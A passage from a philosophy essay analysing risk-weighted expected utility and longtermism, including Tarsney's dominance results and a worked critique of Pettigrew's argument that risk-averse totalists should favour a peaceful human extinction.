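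Suppose survival is equally likely to lead to 10¹⁵ lives or 1.9 × 10¹⁶. The average is still 10¹⁶, so the risk-neutral value of the safety gift remains about 10,000. Under REU, the multiplier for each level of welfare is the slope of r at the probability of reaching that level. The world has a 0.9 chance of reaching 10¹⁵ lives, so those lives get a multiplier of 1.8 and contribute 1,800. It has only a 0.45 chance of reaching 1.9 × 10¹⁶, so the additional 1.8 × 10¹⁶ lives get a multiplier of 0.9. Since survival leads to them only half the time, they contribute 10⁻¹² × 0.5 × 0.9 × 1.8 × 10¹⁶ = 8,100. The gift is worth 9,900 lives, slightly less than its risk-neutral value, so uncertainty about the size of a good future cancels the entire boost.

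The effect is stronger for the largest estimates of what is at stake. Bostrom argues that reducing existential risk would have enormous expected value even if his figure of 10⁵² lives had only a 1% chance of being correct. If the probability of survival is 0.9, the overall probability of such a future is 0.009, and r(p) = p² gives its lives a multiplier of 0.018. A risk-averse totalist should therefore discount Bostrom's expected value by a factor of more than 50. This doesn't change the ranking, because 10⁵² is so large that the safety gift would still be worth about 10³⁶ lives.

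### When extra lives add less value

Flattening value has a different effect from rank weighting. Suppose a totalist maximizes expected utility, but the value of a history is the square root of the number of lives in it. Survival is then worth 10⁸ and extinction 10⁵, so the safety gift adds

10⁻¹² × (10⁸ − 10⁵) = 9.99 × 10⁻⁵.

The health gift adds one life to either history. When a total of N is large, one more life raises its square root by 1 / (2√N), so the gift adds

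0.9 × 1 / (2 × 10⁸) + 0.1 × 1 / (2 × 10⁵) = 5.045 × 10⁻⁷.

The safety gift is now worth about 198 times as much as the health gift, compared with 10,000 times under risk neutrality. The ratio falls because an extra life is worth 1,000 times as much in the short history as in the long one, so about 99% of the health gift's value comes from the 10% chance that humanity goes extinct.

Rank weighting raises the safety gift's lead when value is linear, but slightly lowers it once value flattens in this way. If we apply r(p) = p² to the square roots, the safety gift's value still rises by a factor of 1.8. But extinction now has a weight of 0.19 instead of 0.1, and the health gift does most of its good in that outcome, so its value rises by a factor of about 1.9. The safety gift's lead therefore falls from a factor of 198 to 188.

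These figures depend on what we include in the total value. With a linear value function, we can ignore everything the gifts leave unchanged, including the past, because it adds the same amount to every outcome. With a square-root function, we need the actual total. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, cites an estimate that about 10¹¹ people have lived so far. If their lives were good and the 10¹⁰ in the example didn't include them, the safety gift's lead would rise from 198 to about 640. Totalism also counts any other beings with welfare, wherever they live, and including them would change the lead again.

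| Good lives added to both outcomes | Lead of the safety gift with square-root value |
|---|---|
| None | 198 |
| 10¹¹ | 640 |
| 10¹⁴ | 9,500 |
| 10¹⁶ | 11,250 |
| 10²⁰ | 10,000 |

When the added total is very large, survival and extinction both fall on one short, nearly straight stretch of the curve, so the lead of preventing extinction over the health gift returns to the risk-neutral 10,000. At 10¹⁶ the lead is even higher, because an extra life is worth only 1.4 times as much after extinction as after survival, and the health gift will probably arrive in a surviving world, where extra lives add the least. Flattening value therefore strongly favors the health gift when the total in the extinction outcome is close to zero, but it doesn't always favor it.

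It seems odd that a choice between AI safety and health should depend on how many people lived in the Bronze Age. One could avoid this by counting only future lives, but totalism gives no reason to exclude past ones. And if past welfare has been negative on balance, as it might be once we include animals, the total may be below zero, where the square root isn't defined. These problems give a totalist some reason to prefer rank weighting, which needs no zero point, as a form of risk aversion.

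### Uncertainty about the rest of the world

Nobody knows how much welfare exists beyond what a donation can affect. Tarsney's main result is that this background uncertainty can determine which of two options to choose, without any assumption about the shape of r or the value function.

The result relies on stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of goodness, and more likely to reach some level. In Tarsney's illustration, one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The tails ticket dominates because it has the same chance of paying at least $1 and a better chance of paying $2, even though the heads ticket pays more if the coin lands heads. Anyone who maximizes expected utility or REU must choose the dominant option, as long as the value function always rises and, for REU, the risk function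 does too. But neither gift dominates the other in the original example, because only the health gift guarantees at least 10¹⁰ + 1 lives.

Background uncertainty can create dominance where there was none. Tarsney considers a gamble with an even chance of saving two lives or causing one death, where only the number of lives matters. For any level of total value x, the gamble raises the total to at least x if it saves two lives and the value of the rest of the world falls short of x by no more than two. It lowers the total below x if it causes a death and the value of the rest of the world exceeds x by less than one.

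The first range is twice as wide as the second. So as long as the probability density never changes by more than a factor of two over a distance of three lives, the gamble raises the chance of reaching x. Since this is true for every x, the gamble dominates doing nothing.

This requires the background to have large tails, meaning that its density falls off no faster than exponentially at the extremes, and to be widely dispersed relative to the stakes. Given large tails, enough dispersion will make any option with higher expected value dominate the alternative.

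For ordinary stakes, a little dispersion in the background makes the condition for dominance almost the same as the condition for positive expected value. Suppose the background has exponential tails and Tarsney's agent is 95% sure that the background lies within 500 lives of its central value. A gamble with a 50% chance of causing one death has positive expected value if its chance of saving two lives is above 0.25, and it dominates doing nothing if that chance is above about 0.2523.

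Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2020) proved a similar theorem about money in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*. Accepting an even chance of losing $10 or winning $11 dominates declining it for someone whose wealth already varies, for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of $200 and exponential tails. An investor with $100,000 in a stock index fund faces about five times that much variation in a single day. Yet 71% of the wealthy bank clients in a survey they cite turned down an even chance of losing $500 or winning $550. If people respect dominance, they must be judging such bets separately from the rest of their wealth. A totalist can't justify judging a gift separately from the rest of the world, because total welfare includes both.

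Buchak accepts that background uncertainty can matter in this way. If nothing else is uncertain, a risk-averse donor has a reason to split money between two charities. Suppose each $100 to a charity adds either 1 unit of good or 2, with equal probability, and the two charities' results are independent. Under r(p) = p², splitting $200 adds 2.625 units, while giving it all to one charity adds 2.5. But if one charity has a higher expected value and the background uncertainty is dispersed enough, giving everything to that charity dominates splitting the money.

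### How much uncertainty a long shot needs

Long shots need far more background uncertainty than ordinary gambles do to dominate doing nothing. Tarsney changes the prize in the earlier gamble from two lives to 2,000. The gamble now has positive expected value if the chance of winning is above 0.00025, but it dominates doing nothing only if that chance is above about 0.003, 12 times as high. Tarsney also proves that a gamble with a low enough chance of success can't be dominant, however large the prize.

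For a slight reduction in the risk of existential catastrophe to dominate saving some number of lives for certain, the reduction must be greater than approximately the number of lives divided by the interquartile range of the background, which is the width of its middle half. For example, reducing the risk by 10⁻⁹ is likely to dominate saving 100 lives if the interquartile range is well above 10¹¹ lives. Tarsney finds this "quite plausible—though perhaps not indisputable." If the reduction were only 10⁻³⁰, the range would have to exceed 10³² lives.

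The safety gift lowers the risk by 10⁻¹², and the alternative saves one life, so the threshold for the interquartile range is about 10¹² lives. A direct calculation for a background with exponential tails gives 1.25 × 10¹². Above that threshold, the safety gift dominates for every risk function and value function that always rises. Greaves and MacAskill's figures imply a larger reduction, 4 × 10⁻¹¹ for the cost of saving one life, so an interquartile range of about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ lives would be enough.

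About 10¹¹ people have lived, and Tarsney argues that we can't say whether average welfare on Earth has been positive or negative. Human history alone might therefore make the background uncertain by around 10¹¹ lives, which would meet the second threshold but not the first. To meet the first, the remaining uncertainty would have to come from animals and other planets. One analysis that Tarsney cites puts the size of the universe at no less than 251 times the Hubble volume, and there is no known upper limit.

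Large tails are easier to defend. If we give even a little credence to a distribution with large tails, our overall distribution has large tails, because far enough out that distribution outweighs all the others. A more serious difficulty is that the universe may be infinite. Adding the value of a gift to an infinite total doesn't obviously change the total, and Tarsney has to assume that some theory can still compare such worlds. Expected utility has at least as much trouble with infinite totals, so this difficulty isn't a reason to prefer expected utility.

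If the reduction in risk is too small for dominance, Tarsney holds that a donor may rationally choose either gift. An REU maximizer still ranks the gifts by their risk-weighted values, and the multiplier of 1.8 again makes a difference. At the other extreme, if the background spreads far beyond 10¹⁶ lives, survival or extinction makes little difference to how the world's total ranks among all the possible totals. The multiplier then shrinks toward 1, and the safety gift's lead returns to about 10,000.

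### When the uncertainties are connected

Tarsney's theorems apply only to background uncertainty that is independent of what the gift achieves. The number of people on distant planets may be independent of whether humanity's future is good. But some of our deepest uncertainties affect both the background and the value of the gift. If we learned that suffering outweighs happiness in most lives, for example, we would lower our estimate of past welfare, and probably of the value of survival too.

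This kind of connection can prevent dominance altogether. To dominate the health gift, the safety gift must be no more likely than the health gift to leave total welfare below any given level, however low. If the lowest totals occur in worlds where most lives are bad, survival adds more bad lives in those worlds, so the safety gift makes the lowest totals more likely. More uncertainty about distant planets might not restore dominance, because the thickest part of the lower tail could still consist of worlds in which survival makes things worse.

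## Pettigrew's argument that risk-averse totalists should prefer extinction

If survival could lead to a long future in which vast numbers of beings live lives worse than not existing, extinction is not the worst possible outcome. Preventing extinction makes a wonderful future more likely, but may also make a terrible one more likely. Pettigrew argues that, on assumptions many longtermists accept, a moderately risk-averse totalist should give priority to avoiding the terrible future, and should therefore prefer an early and painless end to humanity.

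Pettigrew presents the argument as a challenge to longtermism, not as advice. He hopes readers will think harder about risk without redirecting their donations. Mogensen takes its target to be the practice of setting priorities by combining a theory of population ethics with a theory of choice and accepting whatever conclusion follows. The argument also challenges Greaves and MacAskill's claim that their case for longtermism still holds under risk aversion.

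### Four futures and two charities

In Pettigrew's model, a donor with a large sum of money can keep it or give it to one of two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund reduces extinction risks and tries to improve future lives, while the Quiet End Foundation works toward a peaceful end to humanity. The world has four possible futures, and the unit of value is one year of human life at an extraordinary level of pleasure.

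| Future | What happens | Value | Probability if the donor keeps the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long happy | 10 billion people at a time live superb lives for a billion years | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Mediocre | A long future of middling quality, or a shorter happy one | 10¹¹ | about 0.99 |
| Extinction | Humanity ends within a century, after mediocre lives | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long miserable | 10 billion people at a time live in unremitting pain for a billion years | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

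The miserable future might come about because a small oligarchy enslaves everyone else. Its value is equal and opposite to the happy future's because Pettigrew assumes the worst pain is as bad as the greatest pleasure is good. He makes the happy future 100 times as likely as the miserable one, as a concession to longtermists who expect the historical growth in well-being to continue. He offers no comparable reason for making the happy future only a thousandth as likely as extinction.

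The Happy Future Fund lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the other charity raises it by the same amount. The probabilities of the three futures without extinction change in proportion to their original sizes, so the Happy Future Fund makes each of them about 0.001% more likely than it was.

In the earlier version of the argument, Pettigrew gives two reasons why a charity devoted to happy futures might make misery more likely. It may succeed in making the future long but fail to make it happy, and its research may backfire. Virologists who engineer dangerous viruses to prepare for them create something that could escape or be stolen, and people who study the worst uses of AI might produce a blueprint for carrying them out.

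### Why the ranking reverses

A risk-neutral totalist should choose the Happy Future Fund. The gift adds about 10⁻¹⁰ to the probability of the happy future and a hundredth as much to the probability of the miserable one. Since the two futures are equally large, the expected net gain is about a billion years of superb life. Saving a hundred young children from a fatal illness would add about 7,000 years of ordinary life.

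Under REU with r(p) = p^1.5, the same gift does harm. The happy future is the best outcome, so its weight is r(0.00001), or about 3.2 × 10⁻⁸, roughly 1/316 of its probability. The miserable future is the worst outcome, so its weight is 1 − r(0.9999999), or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, one and a half times its probability. The happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one but has about a fifth of its weight.

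The next table, calculated from Pettigrew's inputs, shows how each future contributes to the value of a gift to the Happy Future Fund.

| Future | Contribution under expected utility | Contribution under REU with exponent 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Long happy | +1,010 million | +4.8 million |
| Mediocre | +1 million | +1.5 million |
| Extinction | about 0 | about 0 |
| Long miserable | −10.1 million | −15.2 million |
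| Total | +1,001 million | −8.9 million |

The Quiet End Foundation has the opposite effects, so giving to it adds 8.9 million units. The donor therefore ranks giving to it first, keeping the money second, and giving to the Happy Future Fund last.

The reversal comes mostly from discounting the happy future, whose contribution falls by more than 99%. The extra weight on misery raises misery's contribution by only 50%. In Buchak's terms, preventing extinction is now an existential lottery ticket rather than insurance.

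### The break-even condition

How much risk aversion does the reversal need? We can derive the answer from Pettigrew's model, although he does not state it himself. Let p be the probability of the happy future, m the probability of the miserable one, and V the size of each. The mediocre and extinct futures are so much smaller that we can treat their value as zero for now. The REU of the world is then

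V × [r(p) + r(1 − m) − 1].

Suppose a gift makes every surviving future more likely by the same small proportion, ε. The probability of the happy future rises by εp, and the probability of avoiding the miserable one falls by εm. Using the slope of the risk function, r′, as before, the change in REU is approximately

V × ε × [p × r′(p) − m × r′(1 − m)].

For r(p) = pᵏ, the slope at p is k × pᵏ⁻¹. Substituting this and dropping the common factors, we find that preventing extinction raises REU as long as

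pᵏ > m(1 − m)ᵏ⁻¹.

When k = 1, the condition is just that the happy future is more likely than the miserable one. As k rises above 1, the left side shrinks quickly if p is small, while the right side stays close to m. With p = 10⁻⁵ and m = 10⁻⁷, the two sides are equal when 10⁻⁵ᵏ = 10⁻⁷, which gives k = 1.4. Including the value of the mediocre future raises k only to 1.41.

Someone at this break-even point would value an even chance of seeing 100 new bird species as much as seeing about 38 for certain, which is noticeably cautious but not extraordinary.

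The condition has a simpler approximate form when misery is improbable. If the happy future is R times as likely as the miserable one, the break-even exponent is

1 + log(R) / log(1/p).

In Pettigrew's model, that value is 1 + 2/5. The 2 comes from the longtermist's favorable odds of 100 to 1, and the 5 comes from the rarity of the happy future. The same odds would therefore protect the case for survival much better if both long futures were more likely.

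All this assumes that the saved probability divides in proportion. The earlier version assumed a much less favorable split, in which the Happy Future Fund moves two units of probability to the mediocre future and one to the miserable future for every three it moves to the happy one. With that split and the later version's starting probabilities, the break-even exponent falls to about 1.1. The argument therefore depends on what would happen in the particular worlds that a gift saves, as well as on how the future will go on average.

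### The first three premises

Pettigrew sets out his first argument in four premises:

- P1: The morally correct choice for you is the one that the correct decision theory requires when you apply it using some attitudes of your own and some that morality sets.
- P2: The correct decision theory is REU.
- P3: In ethics, you should use your own probabilities and attitude to risk, provided they are rational and reasonable, but morality supplies the values of outcomes.
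- P4: Given our evidence and place in history, a moderately risk-averse person gets the highest REU by giving to the Quiet End Foundation.

He concludes that giving to it is the morally correct choice for anyone who is "even mildly risk-averse." This overstates what P4 supports, since P4 is about moderate risk aversion. Someone with an exponent of 1.2 should still support the Happy Future Fund.

Under P1, a moral choice is a choice of means to good outcomes. Anyone who thinks it is wrong to work toward everyone's death, whatever the benefits, will reject P1, and longtermists can reject it too. MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays on improving the long-term future, focuses on producing good outcomes but doesn't claim that people must maximize the good by any means. Pettigrew considers a related objection, that we owe it to past generations to continue what they built. He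 answers that they wanted humanity to continue in a good way, not in universal misery.

However, a moral ban on hastening extinction doesn't restore the longtermist case for preventing it. If we remove the Quiet End Foundation from the options, the donor in the model still values the Happy Future Fund 8.9 million units less than keeping the money. Saving the hundred children would still do some good, so the donor would rank that first, keeping the money second and preventing extinction last.

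The disputes over independence, free information and betweenness also apply to P2. Buchak notes that Pettigrew himself once argued that only people who maximize expected utility are rational.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) raise a further problem in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*. In their example, civilizations on our planet and a neighboring one will either both become utopias, with probability 0.7, or both become dystopias, with probability 0.3. A utopia is worth 100, a dystopia −100 and an extinct planet 0. A risk-averse totalist with r(p) = p² values this gamble at −2 for a single planet, and so would prefer that neither planet take it. Humanity can die out now, or it can die out after waiting to see whether it develops the technology to stop civilization from arising on the other planet. The probability that it develops this technology is 0.5.

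REU ranks dying out now above waiting (−2 versus −15.5), even though waiting might remove a gamble that the totalist considers unacceptable. Waiting introduces a middle outcome in which both planets are empty. This lowers the probabilities of utopia and dystopia by the same proportion, but it cuts the weight of utopia from 0.49 to 0.1225 and the weight of dystopia only from 0.51 to 0.2775. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether this result is a weighty reason to give up REU. Preferring to die out now seems at least as strange as refusing free information, because the totalist is turning down a chance to prevent the gamble they object to.

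A totalist who rejects REU may still face a version of the argument. Weighted-linear utility, which weights outcomes by their size, would also favor extinction if it gave the miserable future more than about 100 times the weight of the happy one. Expected utility would too, if its value function placed the miserable future more than 100 times as far below extinction as the happy one is above it. But in both cases the factor of 100 comes from the relative odds of the two futures, so it would stay the same if both became a thousand times more likely. REU is unusual in discounting the happy future so heavily just because few other outcomes rank as high.

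Stefánsson, in *Longtermism and social risk-taking*, argues that a longtermist should judge a risky policy together with the other risks society will face, and should then accept some policies that would look too risky in isolation. This could weaken P4 even for someone who accepts P2. But judging risks together, like Thoma's long run of bets, does most to make a risky policy acceptable when good outcomes can offset bad ones, and no later good luck can offset the billion years of misery in Pettigrew's worst outcome.

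Under P3, a person's duties depend on their attitude to risk. Two donors could agree about every probability and every value, yet the one with an exponent of 1.3 ought to fund preventing extinction and the one with an exponent of 1.5 ought to fund bringing it about. That may be acceptable for choices about one's own life, but it is harder to accept when the choice affects everyone. Pettigrew's second argument replaces the donor's attitude to risk with an aggregate of the attitudes of the people affected.

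The requirement that risk attitudes be reasonable doesn't exclude the ones Pettigrew needs. According to Mogensen, Buchak places the limit of reasonable caution near r(0.5) = 1/6, which gives the worse half of a gamble's outcomes five times the weight of the better half. For risk functions of the form pᵏ, this limit is an exponent of about 2.6. If Buchak's limit is right, exponents of 1.5 and 2 are both reasonable, and the argument depends on P4.

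### What a happy future is worth

Pettigrew tests P4 by varying the numbers it depends on. He first raises the value of the happy future while leaving the miserable one unchanged. Perhaps great art, science and philosophy have value beyond the pleasure they bring, and nothing equivalent makes a miserable world worse. With an exponent of 1.5, the Happy Future Fund overtakes the Quiet End Foundation once such goods multiply the happy future's value by about 2.5. With an exponent of 1.6, the factor is about 8. Recalculating from his inputs gives slightly higher figures, 2.9 and 9. With an exponent of 2, the factor is about 900, so a plausible bonus for culture could make the Happy Future Fund the better choice for a donor near the break-even point, but not for one who is much more risk-averse.

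Other changes leave the balance unchanged or make it worse. Counting animals and digital minds increases both the possible happiness and the possible suffering. If both long futures grow in the same proportion, the break-even exponent stays at about 1.4. Pettigrew points out that the welfare of farmed animals has fallen while human welfare has risen, so including them may weaken the reason for expecting the future to be happy.

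One could instead say that the existence of intelligent beings is good in itself, even in a miserable world. Pettigrew doubts this because he thinks we value such beings for what they can do, such as caring for one another or making discoveries, and in the miserable future they never do these things. He gives a similar answer to an appeal to people's preferences. Most people, he says, want humanity to continue only if its future is good, so a miserable future would frustrate those preferences and be even worse.

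The assumption that the two long futures are equal in size can also be challenged from the other direction. Pettigrew notes that if pain can be more intense than pleasure, even expected utility might recommend extinction. With his later probabilities, misery would have to count about 100 times as much as happiness for that to happen. MacAskill personally estimates that, allowing for moral uncertainty, bads such as suffering deserve roughly 4 to 10 times the weight of goods such as happiness. Using those factors in Pettigrew's model doesn't change the expected-utility ranking, but it lowers the break-even exponent to between about 1.28 and 1.2.

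### Changing the other probabilities

Pettigrew's starting probability of extinction, 1 in 100, is lower than two published estimates he mentions, 1 in 6 from the philosopher Toby Ord and 1 in 50 from the forecasting website Metaculus. But he finds that for exponents of 1.5 and above, the Quiet End Foundation ranks first at every probability of extinction. It also ranks first whether the charities can change that probability by 1 in 10 million or 1 in 100.

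These results are so stable because the break-even condition includes the probabilities of the happy and miserable futures, but not the probability of extinction or the size of the gift's effect. The size drops out because a small gift scales the gains and losses together. Both checks therefore vary quantities that hardly affect the answer, and they give little evidence that the results would hold if more important quantities changed, such as the probabilities of the happy and miserable futures.

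In his third check, Pettigrew considers that a charity might spend part of its money on making the future better if there is one. To keep the comparison fair, he gives the Quiet End Foundation the same ability, and uses a number, n, to control how much both charities improve the future. He multiplies the chance of the happy future by 2n and the chance of the mediocre one by n, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Because the mediocre future is so likely, the result is roughly to double the chance of the happy future and divide the chance of the miserable one by n.

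With an exponent of 1.5, the Happy Future Fund quickly comes to rank above the Quiet End Foundation as n rises. With an exponent of 1.7, the Quiet End Foundation ranks higher until n is nearly 5, and with an exponent of 2 it still ranks higher at n = 9. Pettigrew concludes that at this level of caution the shift toward improving the future would have to be very dramatic.

But the Happy Future Fund overtakes the Quiet End Foundation soon after n = 9. A calculation from the same model puts the crossing point at about n = 9.8 with an exponent of 2, and only about n = 10.5 with an exponent of 5. More risk aversion makes little difference because the comparison by then depends mainly on the mediocre future.

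The original model, without these improvements, shows why. Nearly all the probability that the Happy Future Fund takes from extinction goes to the mediocre future, which adds 10⁻⁵ × 10¹¹, or a million units, to expected value. If misery had a probability of 1 in 100 million instead of 1 in 10 million, the additional risk of misery would subtract almost the same amount. A convex risk function magnifies both effects to nearly the same degree, because a future at least as good as the mediocre one is almost certain. If the probability of misery were 1 in 120 million, preventing extinction would be preferable for every exponent up to about 18.

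Pettigrew's result therefore holds only if the miserable future is at least about a tenth as likely as he assumes. Nobody has good evidence about a probability that small, and his estimate could easily be off by a factor of 10 or more in either direction. If the long futures were much larger than 10¹⁹ while the mediocre one stayed the same size, his result would hold with an even smaller chance of misery. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also argue that direct work against miserable futures may be better than either charity.

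### How much depends on 1 in 100,000

The model's result depends most on the probability of the happy future. The table shows the break-even exponent for different values of that probability, using the condition derived above. In the middle column, the happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one, as Pettigrew assumes. In the last column, it is only 10 times as likely.

| Probability of the happy future | Break-even exponent if happiness is 100 times as likely as misery | Break-even exponent if happiness is 10 times as likely as misery |
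|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| 1 in 100 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1 in 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 in 2 | 7.7 | 4.6 |

In every row after the first, misery is more likely than Pettigrew assumes, at least in the middle column, yet the case for extinction is weaker. If the happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one and has a probability above about 5.5%, the break-even exponent exceeds 2.6. Under Buchak's suggested limit, no reasonable attitude to risk described by pᵏ would then favor extinction. If the happy future is only 10 times as likely, it would need a probability of about 23% for the same result.

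It isn't absurd to give the happy future a very low probability, since it requires superb lives for nearly everyone for a billion years, and most possible futures fall short of that. The low value the model gives to the alternatives is much harder to defend. The mediocre future is worth one hundred-millionth as much as the happy one, and the model includes nothing in between. If the mediocre future lasts a billion years with 10 billion people at a time, the average person's hundred-year life contains a net benefit equal to about 30 seconds of the happy future's pleasure.

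Adding intermediate futures changes the result. Suppose there is also a 1 in 2,000 chance of a long future that is 1% as good as the happy one, and a 1 in 200,000 chance of a long future that is 1% as bad as the miserable one, which keeps the odds at 100 to 1. With an exponent of 1.5, the Happy Future Fund now beats the Quiet End Foundation, even though the two extreme futures keep their original values and probabilities. With an exponent of 2, the chance of the moderately good future would have to be about 1 in 90 for the Happy Future Fund to win.

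Thoma and Weisberg's objection about finely described outcomes therefore applies especially strongly here. Pettigrew treats the mediocre future as a catch-all for many histories of roughly equal value, but it would be surprising if 99% of our probability belonged to futures with value so close to zero.

Some longtermists expect the future to fall far short of its potential, but by much less than in Pettigrew's model. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse for the research organization Forethought, examines whether future people will converge on good values or compromise between different ones. MacAskill had previously put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it might be, but the essay's arguments led him to raise his estimate to between 5% and 10%. The corresponding figure in Pettigrew's model is 0.001%.

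The two scales don't match exactly, because MacAskill and Moorhouse measure against a "best feasible" future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, which in Pettigrew's model is the mediocre future. His happy future is rarer. We can still work out what MacAskill's average implies if we ignore futures better than the best feasible one. The worst case for the Happy Future Fund is that the whole average comes from a 5% chance of the best feasible future, with nothing of value otherwise. Even then, if equally large misery is a hundredth as likely, the break-even exponent is about 2.5. It is higher if the value is spread more evenly across possible futures. These estimates are judgments, but a donor who agrees with them and with the 100-to-1 odds has little reason to accept P4.

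In the example of the two gifts, suppose survival still has a probability of 0.9, but 1% of that probability belongs to a future with 10¹⁶ bad lives, each as bad as a good life is good. With r(p) = p², the safety gift is worth about 17,400 good lives, down from 18,000 when misery was impossible. The health gift is worth 1. At that level of risk aversion, the donor would prefer extinction only if at least 45% of the probability of survival belonged to the miserable future. For a risk-neutral donor, the threshold is 50%.

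## Whose attitude to risk should count

Pettigrew's argument so far applies only to risk-averse donors. A risk-neutral donor who accepts all of Pettigrew's probabilities should still try to prevent extinction. But the donor won't live in the long happy future or the long miserable one, and the people who will may be more risk-averse. Buchak and Pettigrew both hold that when we choose for other people, their attitudes to risk matter. If so, even a risk-neutral totalist may have to make the risk-averse choice.

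Thoma's *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) illustrates the problem with two treatments for a life-threatening condition. The first is certain to shorten the patient's life by 2 years. The second has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise doesn't shorten it. The second treatment's expected loss is 1.8 years, so a risk-neutral patient would choose it. A risk-averse patient with r(p) = p² would consider it as bad as a certain loss of 3.4 years and choose the first. A doctor choosing for the patient might be free to apply any rational attitude to risk, including the doctor's own. Alternatively, morality might require the doctor to apply one particular attitude for every patient, or to defer to the patient's attitude.

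The way people ordinarily choose for others doesn't settle whose attitude to risk should count. Thoma cites a meta-analysis that found little relation between what people choose for others and what they predict those others would choose. People also weren't consistently more cautious when choosing for others than for themselves.

### Buchak's Risk Principle

Under Buchak's Risk Principle, in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (2019), someone choosing for another person should use that person's attitude to risk if they know it. If they don't, they should assume the most risk-averse attitude that is reasonable.

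The idea is to take only risks that nobody could reasonably complain about. In Buchak's example, the driver of a carpool discovers that the back seatbelts don't work. The driver needs the passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but not to fix the belts first and arrive late, even if everyone would have preferred to leave on time. Tastes, by contrast, have no default, so a vague memory that a friend once ordered vanilla ice cream is reason enough to buy them vanilla.

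We don't know the risk attitudes of future people. Buchak therefore derives a Future Risk-Avoidance Principle: if a decision mainly affects a large group of future people, we should give its worse consequences proportionally much more weight than its better ones.

How much more depends on the limit of reasonable caution. At Buchak's tentative limit, the worse half of a gamble's outcomes gets five times the weight of the better half, so r(0.5) = 1/6. For risk functions of the form pᵏ, solving 0.5ᵏ = 1/6 gives k = log 6 / log 2, or about 2.6. At this limit, the birdwatcher Sheila would value an even chance of seeing 100 new species about as much as seeing 17 for certain. Buchak's only evidence for the ratio is that it roughly matches the extra weight people gave to the worse-off half of patients in one hypothetical medical choice. That finding is about fairness between people, so it only weakly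 supports a limit on caution about risk.

A simplified climate example shows how much the default can matter. An "industrious" policy permits unlimited emissions, while a "precautionary" one restricts them. The table gives Buchak's figures for future people and the value of each policy, calculated from those figures.

| Policy | Chance of drastic warming | Utility if it happens | Utility otherwise | Expected utility | REU with exponent 2.5 |
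|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrious | 0.05 | −10,000 | 500 | −25 | −764 |
| Precautionary | 0.01 | −10,000 | 0 | −100 | −248 |

Risk-neutral future people would prefer the industrious policy, but they would prefer precaution if their risk-aversion exponent were above about 1.2. Present people lose much less from warming and prefer the industrious policy whether or not they are risk-averse. Buchak argues that future people's preference should prevail because they are at least as numerous and have more at stake.

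Extinction is a harder case than climate change. Climate precautions make the worst outcome less likely but sacrifice some benefits in the better one, whereas preventing extinction makes both the best and the worst futures more likely. Buchak leaves open what to do when a policy might have wonderful consequences for present people and terrible ones for future people. She also commits only to counting people in roughly the next 200 years, while the futures Pettigrew considers last a billion years.

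### Pettigrew's second argument

Pettigrew supports deference with a story about eight hikers roped together on a snowy mountain. Their leader must decide, without consulting the others, whether to climb a dangerous section. If she falls, everyone will be badly hurt. All eight agree about the probabilities and about how good each outcome would be, but three are more risk-averse and would go down, while the other five would climb. Pettigrew thinks the leader should nevertheless take the group down.

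He accepts the idea behind Buchak's principle but finds it too strict. The principle would forbid taking a risk for an acquaintance even if the chance that they would refuse it were only one in a million. He also thinks a government may build nuclear power stations even though some reasonable citizens consider them too dangerous. And caution seems unnecessary when nobody can come to harm. If a holiday in Budapest is sure to be very good, and one in Bucharest will be either good or wonderful, you may choose Bucharest for yourself and a risk-averse companion.

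Pettigrew's revised principle therefore covers only choices that might harm people. It has three parts:

- When choosing for one person whose attitude is uncertain, combine the attitudes they might have according to how likely each is, but give extra weight to the more risk-averse ones.
- When choosing for a group whose members differ, combine their attitudes, again giving extra weight to the more risk-averse members.
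- When it is uncertain who will be affected or what their attitudes are, do this for each possible population. Then combine the results by probability, with extra weight for the more risk-averse populations.

To combine attitudes, he suggests a weighted average of the risk functions:

r(p) = λ₁r₁(p) + … + λₙrₙ(p),

where the weights λ add up to 1 and are larger for more risk-averse people. Suppose the hikers have an even chance of reaching the summit, with values of 100 for the summit, 0 for injury and 38 for going down. Five hikers are risk-neutral and value the climb at 50, while three have r(p) = p² and value it at 25. With equal weights, the group's value for the climb is 40.6, so they should climb. If each cautious hiker counts double, it falls to 36.4, and they should go down.

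In his second argument, Pettigrew keeps the premises that moral choice is a choice of means to good outcomes and that REU is the correct decision theory, but he replaces the donor's own attitude to risk with the combined attitude of everyone the choice might affect. He says that most people are risk-averse and that this will probably remain true. He therefore considers it plausible, though not proven, that the combined attitude is cautious enough to favor the Quiet End Foundation over the Happy Future Fund. If it is, he argues, everyone should support a peaceful end to humanity, including people who are risk-neutral or enjoy risk.

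His suggested average does not readily support that conclusion. An option's REU under an average of several risk functions equals the same average of its REUs under each function. In his model of four futures, a gift to the Happy Future Fund is worth 1,001 million units to a risk-neutral donor and −8.9 million to a donor whose risk function has an exponent of 1.5. A small group of risk-neutral people can therefore outweigh everyone else in the model.

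| Attitude of everyone else | Value of the gift under that attitude | Weight on risk-neutral people needed to favor the gift |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent 1.5 | −8.9 million | 0.9% |
| Exponent 2 | −18 million | 1.8% |
| Exponent 2.6, Buchak's limit | −24 million | 2.3% |

People who like risk have even more influence. For someone with an exponent of 0.5, the gift is worth about 160 billion units, so giving such people a weight of 1 in 7,000 would be enough to outweigh a population at Buchak's limit. They dominate the average because the happy future has a probability of only 1 in 100,000, and cautious people give it almost no weight.

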